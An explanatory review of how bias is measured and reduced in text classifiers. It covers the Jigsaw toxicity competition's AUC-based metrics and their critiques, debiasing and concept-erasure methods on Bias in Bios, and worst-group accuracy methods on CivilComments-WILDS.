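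According to Vasserman, the winners used the pretrained language model BERT and weighted the training comments by the identities they mention, so that mistakes on some comments counted for more. The third-placed team used BERT and GPT-2, another pretrained language model, according to sakami0000's code in *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*. yurayli's notes on a top-5% entry, in *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, describe such weighting, or a custom training objective, as necessary to reduce bias. That entry also used the share of raters who called a comment toxic as its training target, instead of a yes-or-no label.

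Much of the difference in scores seems to come from the language models. The entry from johanmodin used no pretrained network and must have scored about 0.934, judging by the standings. Packt's *Transformer-based solution* reports 0.943 for a single small BERT model and just under 0.947 for a combination of BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, which would have reached the top ten. A better language model will tend to raise all four parts of the score at once, so a team could climb the ranking even if its classifier didn't treat groups more equally.

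The small differences between entries are also uncertain. If the final test set had the same proportions as the training data, it contained about 590 comments mentioning homosexuality, of which about 170 were toxic. A subgroup AUC of 0.90 on those comments has a margin of error of about ±0.03. Comparisons between entries are more precise because all the teams were scored on the same comments, but close ranks are still weak evidence that one entry is better than another.

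Later scores under the same name may not be comparable to earlier ones. OpenAI's mlebench, which reuses Kaggle contests to test AI systems, rounds every prediction to 0 or 1 before calculating the AUCs. An AUC calculated from rounded predictions is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate at a threshold of 0.5. In the worked example, rounding would lower the BPSN AUC from 0.81 to 0.75.

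### What AUC hides

A site that deletes comments has to choose a threshold, and AUC does not show how the classifier behaves at that threshold. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) compares two classifiers on ten cases. The one with the higher AUC (0.88 versus 0.84) gets at most 80% of the cases right at any threshold, while the other gets 90% right at its best threshold. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that good results on their measures do not mean equally good results at every threshold. CivilComments-WILDS avoids the problem by measuring the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions for the group where it is lowest.

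A small change in a comment's toxicity score can change its label if the score is near the threshold. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources and replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures. On Reddit comments, the average effect of a name on the toxicity score ranged from about −0.02 to just over +0.03. Yet roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label, depending on the threshold.

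In their simplest example, "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69. Both could rank above every harmless comment, giving a perfect AUC, but a site that deletes comments scoring above 0.8 would delete only the first. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) propose a similar test for identity terms, which measures how much a prediction changes when one term replaces another. They report that toxicity classifiers label "Some people are gay" toxic but not "Some people are straight".

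AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether the scores match real frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 70% of the comments that score 0.7 are toxic. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues point out that halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged, since the order stays the same. A site that deleted everything above 0.5 would then delete nothing. Halving the scores only for comments about Muslims would also leave the subgroup AUC unchanged, although the BNSP AUC would probably fall.

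Finally, the three AUCs barely change when scores shift too little to put a harmless comment above a toxic one. The equality gaps do change, but the Kaggle score leaves them out, and later research has done the same. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), for instance, measures the bias of a hate-speech classifier by the generalised means of the three AUCs.

### Is AUC suitable for testing fairness?

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues object most strongly to using AUC as proof that a system is fair. They cite PATTERN, a tool the US Department of Justice uses to estimate whether federal prisoners will reoffend. A 2020 report called the tool racially neutral because its AUCs for different racial groups were nearly equal.

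Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, show why that conclusion doesn't follow. They trained a model on defendant data from COMPAS, another tool for predicting reoffending. Within each group, its AUC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, so it seemed slightly better for Black people. But when a Black person who did not reoffend was compared with a white person who reoffended violently, the model ranked the Black person as safer only 60% of the time. With the races reversed, the figure was 81%.

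The worked example showed the same weakness, since the subgroup AUC was perfect and the BPSN AUC was not. BPSN and BNSP AUC compare scores across groups, so this objection applies only when subgroup AUC is used alone. The objections about thresholds and calibration apply to all three AUCs.

Baker, Bosch and colleagues, in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, reply that any measure used alone has most of these faults. Accuracy, for example, also ignores calibration, and it is misleading when one class is rare. If 8% of comments are toxic, a classifier that labels every comment harmless is 92% accurate. Baker and colleagues recommend using AUC alongside other measures, including measures of bias. When only some thresholds matter, they suggest partial AUC, which covers only that range. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) proposes training with fairness constraints based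 on the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUC is the area under this curve.

The reply is convincing for a service like Perspective, whose developers cannot know which thresholds its customers will choose. It is less helpful to a site that has already chosen a threshold, because that site can measure the false positive rate for each group on its own comments at that threshold. It has little reason to rely on an average over thresholds it will never use.

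Baker and colleagues also argue that AUC is useful when developers plan to set a different threshold for each group later. In the worked example, thresholds of 0.5 for the background and 0.78 for the subgroup would solve the problem. But the site would need to detect reliably which groups each comment mentions, and accept that a writer could get a more lenient threshold for an insult just by mentioning the group.

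## How well do debiasing methods work on Bias in Bios?

Several methods narrow the gap between women and men on Bias in Bios, but those that hide gender more completely tend to make the classifier get more occupations wrong. The easiest effective method is to train on equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, which in one study cut the average gap by a third with no loss of accuracy. Debiasing a language model before training it on the biographies has achieved little. Most of these results come from BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019, and are now mainly of historical interest.

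### Balancing women and men within each occupation

If 15 of every 100 surgeons in the training data are women, a classifier can gain accuracy by treating signs of a woman as evidence against "surgeon". Balancing the genders within each occupation removes that incentive. Subsampling deletes men's biographies at random until 15 of each gender remain, and oversampling repeats women's biographies until there are 85 of each. Reweighting keeps every biography but counts mistakes on some of them less. In each occupation, Cheng and colleagues gave biographies of the rarer gender a weight of 1 and the rest a weight equal to the rarer gender's count divided by the more common gender's. Each male surgeon in the example would have a weight of 15/85, or about 0.18, so men and women would each have a total weight of 15.

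Subsampling discards a lot of data. It would keep about 30% of the surgeons and 18% of the nurses, and about 180 of the roughly 900 rappers in the training set. Like the weights of Cheng and colleagues, it also makes strongly gendered occupations rarer overall, so a classifier may predict them less often.

Orgad and colleagues tested subsampling, oversampling and scrubbing with RoBERTa. In some runs they fine-tuned all of the model's weights on the biographies, and in others they froze the model and trained only a final classification layer. They report the sum of the absolute TPR gaps. The table shows that sum divided by 28, which gives the average per occupation. The RMS gap for the same classifier would be at least as large as this average.

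| Training data | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Average gap, fine-tuned | Accuracy, frozen | Average gap, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.1% | 8.5 points | 82.4% | 11.0 points |
| Oversampled | 85.2% | 7.7 points | 81.5% | 5.5 points |
| Subsampled | 86.1% | 5.7 points | 83.1% | 5.8 points |
| Scrubbed | 85.1% | 7.2 points | 80.7% | 11.3 points |

Subsampling worked best in the fine-tuned model. Oversampling halved the gap in the frozen model but barely helped the fine-tuned one, probably because a network that can adjust all its weights can memorise the repeated biographies.

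The accuracy figures make balancing look somewhat better than it is, because gender did not help predict occupation in the gender-balanced test set. On the ordinary test set, where gender does help, a classifier trained on balanced data would probably be somewhat less accurate than one trained on the original data. The remaining gap of 5.7 points also overstates the bias, since some of the gap is due to chance. However, most of the improvement from subsampling disappeared when the researchers retrained the last layer of the fine-tuned model on the original data.

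### Changing the training objective

Balancing requires a gender label for every training biography, which an employer may not have or may not be allowed to collect. Romanov and colleagues designed a penalty that uses first and last names instead. A name's word embedding reflects the gender, and to some extent the race and age, of the people who usually have that name. The penalty discourages any link between the embedding and how well the classifier does:

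Training loss = classification loss + λ × size of the covariance between the probability given to the true occupation and the name embedding

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one coordinate of the name embedding is +1 for every woman and −1 for every man. In an occupation where women's share is π, the covariance for that coordinate is 2π(1 − π) times the difference between the average probabilities for women and men, so it is zero only when the two averages are equal. The penalty would be weakest where one gender is rarest, because the same difference produces only about a third as much covariance in an occupation that is 10% women as in a balanced one. The classifier needs names only during training, so it can be used on anonymous biographies afterwards.

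Adversarial training needs gender labels. A second network, the adversary, learns to infer each person's gender from the classifier's predictions, and the classifier learns to predict occupations while making the adversary fail.

Cheng and colleagues ran both methods and several others on scrubbed biographies. These are their RMS gaps.

| Method | Bag of words | Averaged embeddings | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
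| Reweighting | 0.078 | 0.061 | 0.11 |
| Name-embedding penalty (λ = 2) | 0.074 | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 0.14 | 0.15 | – |
| Separate classifier for each gender | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.22 |
| Reductions | – | 0.035 | – |
| Separate thresholds for each gender | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison doesn't include an untreated classifier. The closest substitute is Romanov and colleagues' own bag-of-words network, which had an RMS gap of 0.111 on scrubbed text. If that is a fair baseline, the name penalty removed about a third of the gap that remained after scrubbing. It did as well as reweighting, which used the gender labels.

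Adversarial training did worse than that baseline, apparently because it pushes the classifier towards demographic parity. To defeat the adversary, the classifier has to label similar shares of women and men as nurses. Even a perfect classifier would fail to do this, and pursuing it can widen a TPR gap. Giving the adversary the true occupation as well would push the classifier towards equalized odds instead.

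Separate classifiers for women and men produced the largest gap in the table, 0.22 with BERT. A classifier trained only on men has few examples of nurses and assigns that occupation a low probability, so it is likely to miss the male nurses in the test data. The reductions method repeatedly retrains the classifier with different penalties for different mistakes. It had the smallest gap of any method that changes the data or the training, but it required too much computation to run with BERT and failed to reduce the gap with bags of words. Separate thresholds for women and men eliminated the gap, but they require each person's gender at decision time.

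For the two simpler kinds of classifier, accuracy in this study is a poor measure of how much debiasing hurts performance. The accuracies range from 88% to 98%, but each is an average over 28 separate yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this person a surgeon?" A program that always answered "no" would be right 27 times out of 28, or 96.4% of the time. Reductions (88%) and reweighting (92% or 94%) both score lower than that. BERT's accuracies are more useful because it had to choose one of the 28 occupations. It was right 84% of the time with reweighting and 85% with separate thresholds.

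### Projecting gender out of the embeddings

Concept erasure leaves the text and the language model alone and edits the embeddings that the model produces. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this in four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the embeddings. It finds a direction w, scaled to length 1, along which women's and men's biographies differ.
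2. Remove that direction from every embedding x by calculating x′ = x − (x · w)w, where x · w measures how far x extends along w.
3. Train a new gender classifier on the altered embeddings and remove its direction too. Repeat until the classifier does no better than chance.
4. Train the occupation classifier on what remains.

Suppose, for example, that each embedding has two coordinates. The first is +1 if the text contains words typical of women's biographies and −1 if it contains words typical of men's. The second is +1 for nursing words and −1 for surgical words. A female nurse's biography then has the embedding (1, 1) and a male nurse's has (−1, 1). The first gender classifier has the weight vector w = (1, 0). For the female nurse's biography, x · w is 1, so its embedding becomes (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). The male nurse's also becomes (0, 1).

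If half the nurses and half the surgeons are women, the procedure stops after the first round. The second coordinate is unrelated to gender but still separates nurses from surgeons perfectly. Suppose instead that there are as many nurses as surgeons, but 90% of the nurses and 10% of the surgeons are women. After the first round, a classifier that guesses "woman" from nursing words is still right 90% of the time. The second round therefore removes the second coordinate too, which leaves every biography at (0, 0), with no information about gender or occupation.

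Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so each round removes much less. But INLP finds its directions one at a time and may remove more than necessary. R-LACE, a later method by some of the same researchers, sets up a game between a linear classifier trained to predict gender as well as possible and a projection chosen to make that classifier do as badly as possible.

LEACE, from 2023, uses a single formula instead of repeated rounds. The formula makes the smallest change to the embeddings, measured by average squared distance, that gives women and men the same average embedding. This equality is necessary and sufficient to prevent a linear classifier trained in the usual way, such as logistic regression, from predicting gender better on average than a classifier that ignores the embedding.

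In the unbalanced example, women average 0.8 on the second coordinate and men average −0.8. LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero and subtracts each person's gender average from the second. Female nurses move to 0.2 and male nurses to 1.8, while male surgeons move to −0.2 and female surgeons to −1.8. Both genders now average zero, and the sign still separates nurses from surgeons, so LEACE keeps the occupation information that INLP removed. LEACE's guarantee is narrow, however. Logistic regression would learn nothing about gender from these numbers, but guessing "woman" for every positive number would be right 90% of the time.

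### Erasing gender from nonlinear classifiers

A neural network can find patterns that a linear classifier cannot, so it can often recover gender after linear erasure. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, attacked erased embeddings with several nonlinear classifiers and recorded the most successful result. Always guessing "man" would be right for about 54% of the biographies. Even after the best earlier erasure method they tried, an attacker could beat that baseline by 8 percentage points with frozen BERT embeddings and by 14 with fine-tuned ones.

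The debiasing method Obliviator reduces HSIC, a statistic that measures both linear and nonlinear dependence. With suitable settings, HSIC is zero only if the embedding and gender are independent. In each of several rounds, a small network lowers the embedding's dependence on gender while trying to preserve its dependence on the original embedding and, in one version, on the occupation labels. A second step then makes the remaining information easier to use in the next round. Accuracy at predicting gender eventually falls close to chance.

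Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler design. An encoder turns each embedding into an erased version, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original from the erased version plus the person's gender. Since the decoder already has the gender, the erased version doesn't need to store it. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus an HSIC penalty for any dependence on gender, and it uses no occupation labels. The table gives their approximate results for frozen embeddings from four language models.

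| Language model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Occupation accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The new method is clearly better than Obliviator at equal levels of erasure. The 81% for Llama is less impressive because the attacker still identified gender 63% of the time. The models are also small by the standards of late 2026.

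Removing the last traces of gender sharply reduces occupation accuracy. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), by Saillenfest and Lemberger, erases gender by making the distributions of women's and men's embeddings match, while keeping a chosen number of dimensions. With 200 dimensions, gender accuracy was 56.8% and occupation accuracy was 68.5%. With 50, gender accuracy fell 2.8 points to 54.0%, which is chance level, and occupation accuracy fell 14.3 points to 54.2%.

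### Why erasing gender costs accuracy

Some of this loss in accuracy is unavoidable, because occupation is correlated with gender. The gender balances reported in *Fair Enough* allow a rough estimate of the minimum. Dietitians, nurses, models, psychologists, teachers and physicians together make up about 37% of the women in Bias in Bios but only 18% of the men. If an embedding contains no trace of gender, any classifier that uses it must assign equal shares of women and men to these six occupations. The difference of about 20 points then becomes errors, which are fewest if they all fall on women, the smaller group. At least 9% of all biographies would be mislabeled, so accuracy could not exceed about 91%.

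Akbari and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion. Obliviator, using occupation labels and DeepSeek embeddings, erased gender with only a mild loss of accuracy. They infer that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a link in the real world. The estimate above suggests that they are partly right. The best results so far, around 75%, are well below 91%, so better embeddings and methods could still improve them considerably. But no model can remove the part of the accuracy loss that comes from the gender balance of the occupations.

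Simai and colleagues make the same point in their theory, which guarantees perfect preservation only if everything worth keeping is independent of gender. To test what happens otherwise, they used artificial data with three useful quantities and increasingly tied one of them to the attribute they were erasing. Their method kept the attribute hidden throughout and preserved the other two quantities almost perfectly, but it preserved less and less of the third as the tie grew stronger.

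Complete erasure would not guarantee a TPR gap of zero either. Suppose 90 of 100 women are nurses, and 10 of 100 men. A classifier that cannot detect gender might label 50 people in each group as nurses. If it recognises all 10 male nurses, its TPR is 100% for men but at most 56% for women, a gap of at least 44 points, even though most of the nurses are women. The TPR gap therefore has to be measured directly, even when gender accuracy is low. Akbari and colleagues found that erasure reduced TPR gaps, but they measured this on a dataset of tweets rather than the biographies.

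### Does debiasing a language model before fine-tuning help?

If the bias came from a language model's pretraining, debiasing the model once would benefit everyone who fine-tuned it later. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, using RoBERTa and scrubbed biographies. Before fine-tuning, they applied SentDebias, which subtracts a gender direction from the embeddings, at up to 50 times the standard strength. They also tried adding random noise to the embeddings and, in the most drastic version, replacing the pretrained weights with random ones.

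To check the effect on the model itself, they compared how likely it was to complete sentences such as "___ is a nurse" with "she" or "he". To check the effect on the task, they fine-tuned each version of the model and divided the true positive rate for women by the rate for men in each occupation.

The changes greatly altered the model's pronoun preferences but hardly affected the final classifier. Even with SentDebias, its rate of recognising surgeons was 1.3 times as high for men as for women. After the strongest treatment, the pattern of bias across the 28 occupations correlated at 0.96 with the untreated pattern. The most informative result came from starting with random weights, which lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 80.4% but produced roughly the same disparities. That network had never read anything except the biographies, so it must have learned its bias from them.

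A regression over all the versions supported the same conclusion. A 10% increase in women's share of an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the TPR ratio. A reduction in pronoun bias as large as the one SentDebias achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%, in the wrong direction.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this design with BERT, averaging five runs for each version. They also found that adding noise to the model or skipping its pretraining left the bias in the final classifier mostly unchanged. They then looked for words in the biographies whose BERT embeddings were close to those of "he" and "she", checked them by hand, and deleted the top 75 from the data. In the pretrained model, bias fell in every occupation. The paper charts this result but does not report an average gap or how much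 the deletions lowered occupation accuracy.

There is some contrary evidence. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, reduced bias while fine-tuning a model on one task and then reused the model for others. According to Steed and colleagues, this intermediate step can reduce bias in the later tasks. Unlike SentDebias, it trains the model to make fairer decisions on an actual task, which may change more than how the model represents a list of gendered words.

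Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, found a smaller benefit. They applied three debiasing methods to BERT-large and ALBERT-large before fine-tuning. None significantly reduced the TPR differences on its own, but changing the biographies did. The best result came from combining the two, with a model pretrained on text with gender words swapped and then fine-tuned on biographies together with gender-swapped copies. They also question whether the pronoun test used by Steed and colleagues is suitable for SentDebias, which alters the embeddings of gender words more than those of occupations. A drop in pronoun bias may therefore exaggerate how much bias SentDebias removed. This weakens the conclusion about SentDebias but not the result with random weights.

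### A conflict over balanced data

Steed and colleagues also balanced the genders within each occupation, but this made almost no difference. The pattern of bias afterwards correlated at 0.94 with the pattern before. Baksi and colleagues also found no benefit. Orgad and colleagues, however, found that subsampling reduced the average gap by a third and lowered the correlation between the gaps and women's share of each occupation from 0.76 to 0.32. That correlation could not have fallen so far if the pattern of gaps had stayed nearly the same, so the studies disagree.

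Scrubbing probably explains why the studies disagree about balancing. Orgad and colleagues subsampled the original text, where words like "she" are strong clues to occupation until balancing makes them useless. The two studies that found no effect used scrubbed text, which had already lost its strongest clues. If this is right, balancing and scrubbing have largely the same effect, and an employer gains little from doing both. The reweighting results of Cheng and colleagues fit this explanation less well, since their gap of 0.078 on scrubbed text is below the untreated network's 0.111, though the two figures come from different teams. Training the same model on each of the four combinations of balanced or unbalanced and scrubbed or unscrubbed text would settle the question.

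### Which scores can be compared?

| Study | Classifier | Training text | Measure of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Bag of words, averaged embeddings, BERT | Scrubbed | RMS gap |
| Orgad and colleagues | RoBERTa | Original or scrubbed | Sum of TPR gaps, balanced test set |
| Steed and colleagues | RoBERTa | Scrubbed | TPR ratio |
| Baksi and colleagues | BERT | Scrubbed | TPR ratio |
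| Tokpo and colleagues | BERT-large, ALBERT-large | Original, scrubbed or gender-swapped | TPR difference |
| Akbari and colleagues, Simai and colleagues | Classifiers on frozen embeddings | Not altered by the method | Accuracy of predicting gender |

Readers can compare results within a row if they come from the same kind of classifier. They can also compare Steed and colleagues' results with Baksi and colleagues', at least on whether a method helps, because the two studies have very similar designs. The erasure scores in the last row use the same four language models and the same two accuracies.

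Most other comparisons fail because the results use different measures. A TPR ratio of 1.3 could mean rates of 91% and 70%, a gap of 21 points, or 52% and 40%, a gap of 12. The same classifier could have an RMS gap of 0.11 and an average gap of 8.5 points, so the first figure is not necessarily worse. The scores for erasure cannot be converted into TPR gaps. It is therefore unclear whether the best erasure method of 2026 would leave a smaller gap than deleting biographies until each occupation has as many women as men.

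## How well do training methods protect the worst-served groups on CivilComments?

CivilComments-WILDS is a version of the Jigsaw dataset that scores a toxicity classifier by its accuracy on the group of comments it handles worst. Ordinary classifiers get about 92% of all comments right but fewer than 60% in their worst group. The best methods of 2025 and 2026 raise worst-group accuracy to 73% or 74%. Giving toxic comments as much total weight in training as harmless ones is much simpler and raises it to 69%.

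### Sixteen groups and one score

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets in which models are used on data that differ from their training data. For the toxicity task, they divided the 448,000 Jigsaw comments with identity labels into 269,038 for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing. They split the comments by news article, so that no article's comments appear in both training and test data.

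The evaluation keeps eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. "LGBTQ" combines five of the original labels, including gay, bisexual and transgender. "Other religions" combines Jews, Hindus, Buddhists and atheists. Merging gives each group at least 500 test comments, but a classifier could do badly on comments about Jews without this showing in the score.

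Each of the eight identities has two groups, one for toxic comments and one for harmless comments, which makes 16 groups in total. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any of these groups. The groups overlap because one comment can mention both women and Muslims. Comments that mention none of the eight identities count only towards average accuracy.

Here is an invented test set of 1,000 comments with just two identities.

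| Comments | Number | Classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity mentioned, harmless | 800 | 784 | 98% |
| No identity mentioned, toxic | 60 | 39 | 65% |
| About Muslims, harmless | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| About Muslims, toxic | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| About Christians, harmless | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| About Christians, toxic | 20 | 11 | 55% |

Average accuracy is 93.7%, but worst-group accuracy is 55%. Correcting all nine mistakes in the worst group would raise the average by less than one percentage point, so a developer who tracked only the average would have little reason to correct them.

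Most of this classifier's mistakes on comments about Muslims are harmless comments it labels toxic, while most of its mistakes on comments about Christians are toxic comments it misses. Splitting each group by label shows this difference, which isn't visible in the classifier's overall accuracy of 81% on comments about Muslims and 82% on those about Christians. The split also identifies a classifier that labels every comment harmless, since its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

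### How the training methods work

Ordinary training adjusts a model to minimise its average loss. The loss for a comment is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. In the example, toxic comments about Christians make up 2% of the data, so learning to recognise them reduces the average loss only slightly.

Group balancing gives every group the same total weight. With N comments in G groups, each comment in a group of size n gets this weight:

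weight = N / (G × n)

In the example, a toxic comment about Christians would get a weight of 1,000/(6 × 20), or 8.3, and a harmless comment that mentions no identity would get 0.21. Developers can get much the same effect by sampling the small groups more often. A simpler variant balances only toxic against harmless comments, so it needs no identity labels.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sets the weights by difficulty instead of size. It looks for the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible. After each batch of comments, it updates the weight q of every group and rescales the weights to add up to 1:

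new q = old q × exp(η × the group's loss)

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With η = 0.1, the weights become 47.5% and 52.5%. Over thousands of batches, the weight keeps moving towards the group with the higher loss until the model improves on that group.

Just Train Twice needs no identity labels for its training data. It trains an ordinary classifier, finds the training comments that the classifier gets wrong, and trains a second classifier that gives those comments extra weight. The hope is that the mistakes come mostly from badly served groups, but the method fails if there are too few mistakes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) left the method out of its CivilComments comparison because the ordinary classifier had an error rate of only about 3%, presumably on the training data.

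Last-layer retraining is based on the assumption that an ordinary classifier has learned useful features but combines them badly. It freezes every layer except the last, then retrains that last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The standard version takes this set from validation data, which was not used to train the network.

### Original and current scores

Koh and colleagues published the first results, using DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. Balancing toxic and harmless comments lowered average accuracy to 89.8% but raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. Group DRO with the same two classes as its groups did no better, with a worst-group accuracy of 69.1%.

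They then used the identity labels to divide the training data into four groups, by toxicity and by whether a comment mentions Black people. They chose this identity because non-toxic comments about Black people had been the hardest non-toxic comments to classify. Four training methods that used these groups had worst-group accuracies between 65.6% and 70.0%. Some did slightly better on comments about Black people but worse on other groups. Group DRO with 512 groups, one for every combination of toxicity and the eight identities, performed about the same.

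The table shows a selection of the later results collected by Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*.

| Method | Identity labels in training data | Identity labels in validation data | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | No | 58.6% | 92.1% |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | 69.0% | 89.9% |
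| Last-layer retraining on training data | Yes | Yes | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| LISA | Yes | Yes | 72.6% | 89.2% |
| Just Train Twice | No | Yes | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| GIC | No | Yes | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| POTER | No | Yes | 71.0% | 89.9% |
| LEIA | No | Yes | 72.9% | 90.9% |

LISA trains on blends of examples from different groups, and GIC infers the missing group labels. Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, compares each training comment with a reference set drawn from the validation data and gives more weight to comments that resemble it. LEIA, also from 2026, has the highest worst-group accuracy in the table and loses little average accuracy.

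A method marked "No" in the second column still needs identity labels if developers choose its settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, as they usually do. Some methods use the validation labels more directly, as POTER does to build its reference set. A site with no identity labels could balance toxic and harmless comments, but it could not check which group was worst served.

The highest recent score is 74.0%, from Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. Their method, SCER, calculates the average embedding of each group. Differences between groups with the same label, such as toxic comments about Muslims and toxic comments about women, define a spurious direction. Differences between toxic and harmless comments about the same identity define a core direction. SCER then trains on this loss:

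loss = worst-group loss + λ₁ × reliance on the spurious direction − λ₂ × reliance on the core direction

Reliance on a direction here means how closely the final layer's weights align with it, multiplied by how much the embeddings vary along it. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ control the strength of the two terms.

In the same experiments, LISA scored 73.7% and simple resampling 73.3%. SCER's score varied by about one point between training runs, so its lead over resampling is no larger than that variation. Park and colleagues also used worst-group accuracy to choose the version of every classifier they tested, including the one trained the ordinary way. Their 63.7% baseline for ordinary training therefore benefited from identity labels.

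The size of the groups also limits precision. If the worst group is the toxic comments about other religions, which has 520 test comments, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about four points. Comparisons between methods tested on the same comments are somewhat more precise, but a difference of half a point is not evidence that one method is better.

### Versions that look alike

Ordinary training has an average accuracy of 85.4% in the experiments of Park and colleagues and about 92% in the others, apparently because the test sets differ. The test set of Park and colleagues has 71,854 entries, exactly the sum of the 16 group sizes that Koh and colleagues report for their own. If it combines those groups, a comment about women and Muslims would count twice, and comments that mention no identity, which are easier on average, would be absent. Average accuracies from the two versions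 are therefore not comparable. The worst-group scores appear to cover the same 16 test groups, but Park and colleagues also train on different data, with 148,304 entries instead of 269,038.

A coarser version of the benchmark causes more confusion. It keeps all the comments but sorts them into only four groups, by whether they are toxic and whether they mention any of the eight identities. Its smallest training group has 12,731 comments, compared with 1,003 in Park and colleagues' 16-group version. Park and colleagues report results on the four-group version separately, to compare them with those of an earlier form of group DRO that was tested on it.

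Merging groups hides how poorly a classifier does on the worst-served one. In the invented example, the classifier correctly labels 11 of 20 toxic comments about Christians and 14 of 20 about Muslims. Merging the two groups gives 25 of 40, so the worst-group score would rise from 55% to 62.5% without any change to the classifier.

The same thing would probably happen on the real data. For group DRO trained on the two toxicity classes, Koh and colleagues give accuracies for all 16 groups, and the lowest is 69.2%. The average for the eight toxic groups, weighted by size, is about 75%. The four-group score would be nearly six points higher than the 16-group score, unless the classifier did worse on toxic comments that mention no identity. This estimate is rough because some comments belong to several groups. Six points is more than the difference between group DRO and LEIA in the table above,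 so comparing a four-group result with a 16-group baseline could suggest a large improvement where there was none.

Even results on the same 16 groups can come from models trained with different groups. Ravuru and Srivastava got only 67.1% from SCER with BERT, but they gave it a single yes-or-no feature for whether a comment contained any of ten text patterns, instead of the eight identities.

### Which patterns do the classifiers use?

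Those ten patterns come from UNMASK, an automated search for misleading features. Ravuru and Srivastava gave unlabelled comments to GPT-4o, a large language model, and prompted it for surface patterns written as short pieces of code, such as a check for religious words. It generated 1,695 patterns, and 223 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and faulty code. They then looked for patterns associated with one of the labels in two separate parts of the data and selected the ten strongest.

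A classifier may not use every association in the data. To test whether it uses a given pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o rewrite comments to remove the pattern without changing how toxic they were, then measured how much the classifier's toxicity score fell. These are some of the results for BERT.

| Pattern removed | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Derogatory words such as "idiot" | −67 points |
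| Names of racial, ethnic or religious groups | −52 points |
| Words for sexual orientation | −49 points |
| Religious words | −43 points |
| Frequent use of "you" | −40 points |
| Interjections | −24 points |

Six of the ten patterns contain identity words, and together they cover every identity in the benchmark except male and female. GPT-4o had no access to the identity labels, so this overlap is good evidence that the benchmark's groups affect the classifiers' behavior. A seventh pattern concerns social issues such as racism and sexism. The other three (derogatory words, "you" and interjections) fall outside the identity labels, so a method that balances the 16 groups doesn't specifically address them.

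It is odd to call derogatory words a misleading feature, because the raters were asked to find rude and disrespectful comments, and "idiot" is usually both. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to film reviews, they argued that words like "terrible" predict a negative review because they are what the task measures. The same argument applies to insults. The pattern with "you" is a better candidate for a false cue, since people use the word in both friendly replies and attacks.

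These changes are upper limits because GPT-4o removed all the patterns together when a comment contained several. Part of the 52 points for group names may therefore come from insults deleted in the same edit. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, BERT still responded to nine of the ten patterns, all except interjections. A human reviewer found that 49 of 50 edited comments kept their correct label, so changes in meaning probably explain little of the effect.

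The patterns can also replace identity labels in training. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to form the balanced groups for last-layer retraining and reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.8% with BERT and 72.1% with RoBERTa. They cite 70.1% for retraining with hand-labelled groups. It is unclear why their version works so well on training data when the version in Jo and colleagues' table gained nothing from being used that way. The two used different groups, and other details may also have mattered.

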